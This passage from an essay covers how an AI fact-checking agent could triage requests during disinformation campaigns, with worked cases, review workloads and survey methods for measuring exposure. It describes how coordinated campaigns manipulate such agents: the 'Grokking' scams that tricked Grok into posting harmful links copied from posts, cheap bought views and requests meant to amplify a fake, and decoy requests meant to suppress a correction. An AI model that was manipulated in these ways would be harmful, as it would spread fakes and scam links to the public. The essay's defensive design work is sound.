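**Campaign reports.** Checking Meyer's 141 videos about German elections at four hours each would take one person 564 hours, or fourteen working weeks. Many of the videos shared a format and a distribution network, so an agent could file them together and note only what was new in each. It could send this file to platforms, fact-checkers and the impersonated outlets without publishing an article. ISD's conditions for reporting on the operation again would help the agent decide when the public needs an article.

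**Human review.** Rappler's practice of reviewing every answer won't work for a large service. At one minute each, reviewing answers to the roughly 8,100 daily requests to Grok estimated earlier would take 135 hours, or full working days for about seventeen people. Reviewers should instead see uncertain claims that could cause serious harm, first public verdicts on new claims, and matches that depend on a small detail. The queue should list each claim once, however many people ask about it, so that a campaign can't overwhelm reviewers with copies.

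### Three requests

Someone privately sends the agent the mosquito-salon video before any fact-checker has written about it. The agent finds no other requests about the video. Copies appear on a few channels that often share fakes, but Euronews has never published it. The agent replies that it couldn't find the report on Euronews' own channels, lists where else it looked, and explains that fake videos often carry the logos of real broadcasters. It doesn't yet mention Gdansk, because it hasn't found the original footage.

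The agent publishes nothing and keeps a record of the video for matching. It can reconsider if more people ask about the video in their own words over the next few days. Once it has traced the footage, it can add an entry to a shared database.

In the second case, 300 accounts tag the agent within an hour under copies of a video that accuses a candidate of theft. Their messages are nearly identical, and the video shows 200,000 views. At the prices quoted above, someone could have bought all the views for about €22 and the requests for €15. Most of the accounts are a few days old, but twenty have ordinary histories. The agent estimates that about 3,000 real people have seen the video.

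The agent can send all 300 accounts the same private answer, so it doesn't have to decide which belong to real people. It proposes a note for the video and adds the case to the campaign file, but posts no public replies. A staff member asks the candidate whether a public denial would help.

The third request concerns a video claiming that a herbal tea can replace insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Hundreds of people in several countries have asked about it in different words, and many established accounts are sharing it. The agent doesn't need an earlier debunk of this video, because the medical evidence is clear. It answers everyone immediately and begins with "People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to stay alive, and no tea can replace it."

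It should also publish as widely as it can, through notes, public replies and a prominent article, while a person with medical training reviews the wording. Someone who stops taking insulin can become dangerously ill within a day or so. Even if bots sent some of the early requests, the claim's reach among real users and its potential harm justify publication.

Answering quickly can prevent only part of the spread. Among images that appeared both on the Indian tipline and in public WhatsApp groups, Kazemi and colleagues found that 38.9% of the shares in those groups came after the first tip, so even a perfect correction at that moment would have come too late for the other 61%.

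### Agents that can only reply in public

A bot that can only reply in public can't answer a request without publishing the answer. Staying silent also has a downside, because the asker's followers may still see the fake and the question, with no answer to make them doubt the fake.

A short public reply to an ordinary request under an existing post is probably better than no reply, because most readers of the thread have already seen the claim. The reply should make sense in a screenshot, so "Euronews did not make this video" is better than a summary of the story followed by "false". It should never copy a web address from the post, because the "Grokking" scams got Grok to publish harmful links that way.

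The 300 requests are harder to handle. If each reply got 44 impressions, the median for Grok replies in Bobek and colleagues' study, the bot's replies would get 13,200 impressions in total. If a third of those reached new people, about 4,400 people would see the accusation through the replies or the threads around them, more than the 3,000 who had seen the video. The bot should therefore post at most one reply under each copy of the video and propose a note. Some people who asked sincerely will get no direct reply, though they may find the one already in the thread.

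It is least clear whether an agent should answer when a request starts a new thread, because the asker's followers may not have seen the fake. A short answer still seems reasonable if a real person asked, but nobody has measured how much an answer adds to the reach of such a post. The agent should probably not answer coordinated requests that have almost no other readers.

The bot also shouldn't reserve visible refusals for suspected fakes. Readers would learn what a refusal meant, and a campaign could collect refusals as proof that the bot was hiding something. X could solve most of this by showing Grok's answer only to the person who asked and publishing it more widely when the claim's reach or possible harm justified it.

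### Objections to triage

Any sorting system could turn away sincere people, especially those with new accounts or unusual questions. Answering privately mostly prevents this, because suspicion then affects only whether the agent publishes its answer. Private answers don't help people who share a rumour without asking about it. People whose first language has few fact-checks may also get worse answers, so an agent should spend some effort on languages that generate few requests.

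A more difficult objection is that triage hides information. An agent that answers anyone who asks still decides which of its findings other people see. Hundreds of editors making such decisions will make different mistakes, but a company that runs one agent for millions of people could make the same mistake everywhere. The R Street Institute raises a similar concern about AI note writers, because a few unidentified operators produce a growing share of the notes that users see.

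Companies should therefore publish their rules, along with summaries like those suggested for newsrooms, and let outside researchers inspect a random sample of their decisions. People who appear in a fake should be able to ask for a public correction. These measures would make misuse of the companies' power easier to detect, though they wouldn't remove that power.

Campaigns will also learn the rules. They can use a language model to vary the wording of requests, and they can buy older accounts. Mantzarlis reports that data from the Grok tracker helped expose one user who had subverted the rating of Community Notes on X, which suggests that such attacks can work. X does have defences against coordinated rating, including a test that compares a note's ratings with those from randomly chosen raters.

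The best protection is to give campaigns little to gain. Under this procedure, more requests produce more private answers, and faking a large audience would most often produce a note under the campaign's own post. Neither outcome gives the fake many new viewers. A campaign can still hope for a promoted article, so the decision to promote one needs the strongest evidence of organic reach.

Campaigns could also exploit triage to prevent a correction. If a false story is spreading well among real people, its makers could send hundreds of obviously fake requests about it so that the agent dismisses the story as bait. The agent should therefore discount the suspicious requests but never treat them as a reason to lower its estimate of how many real people have seen the claim.

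### Measuring success

Accuracy is a better measure of success than the number of answers, which an agent could raise by replying to every bot. A company should also record how long genuine askers wait, how often the agent matches a claim to the wrong check, and how many hours staff spend on each planted fake.

To measure exposure cost, a company needs to count the people who first saw a false claim through its agent, which none of these figures does. A platform can estimate this number from its logs by counting the readers of a public answer who had not previously seen a post containing the claim. The logs don't show whether readers had heard the claim elsewhere, so the platform should also survey a random sample of them.

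People sometimes say they remember things they have never seen. The survey can correct for this by including an invented claim that nobody could have met. If a fraction s of readers recognise the real claim and a fraction f recognise the invented one, the share who had actually seen the real claim is about

(s − f) / (1 − f)

If 28% recognise the real claim and 10% the invented one, about 20% had seen the real claim. A public answer with 50,000 readers would therefore introduce the claim to roughly 40,000 of them. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because some readers will have forgotten seeing it.

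First exposures are acceptable if the answer also corrects many believers or warns people who would soon have seen the fake. To find out whether it does, the company could randomly withhold some public answers when the case for publishing is close, then survey similar people in the published and withheld groups a week later. It should ask open questions before mentioning the claim, since the survey could otherwise introduce it. The results would replace the guesses in the break-even formula with measured values for that agent's readers.

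The company should also audit claims the agent decided not to publicise. If many of them later reach a large real audience, the agent is waiting too long. If almost none do, the agent may be judging well, or it may be publishing so readily that it holds back only the fakes least likely to spread. The count of first exposures would help show which explanation is right.
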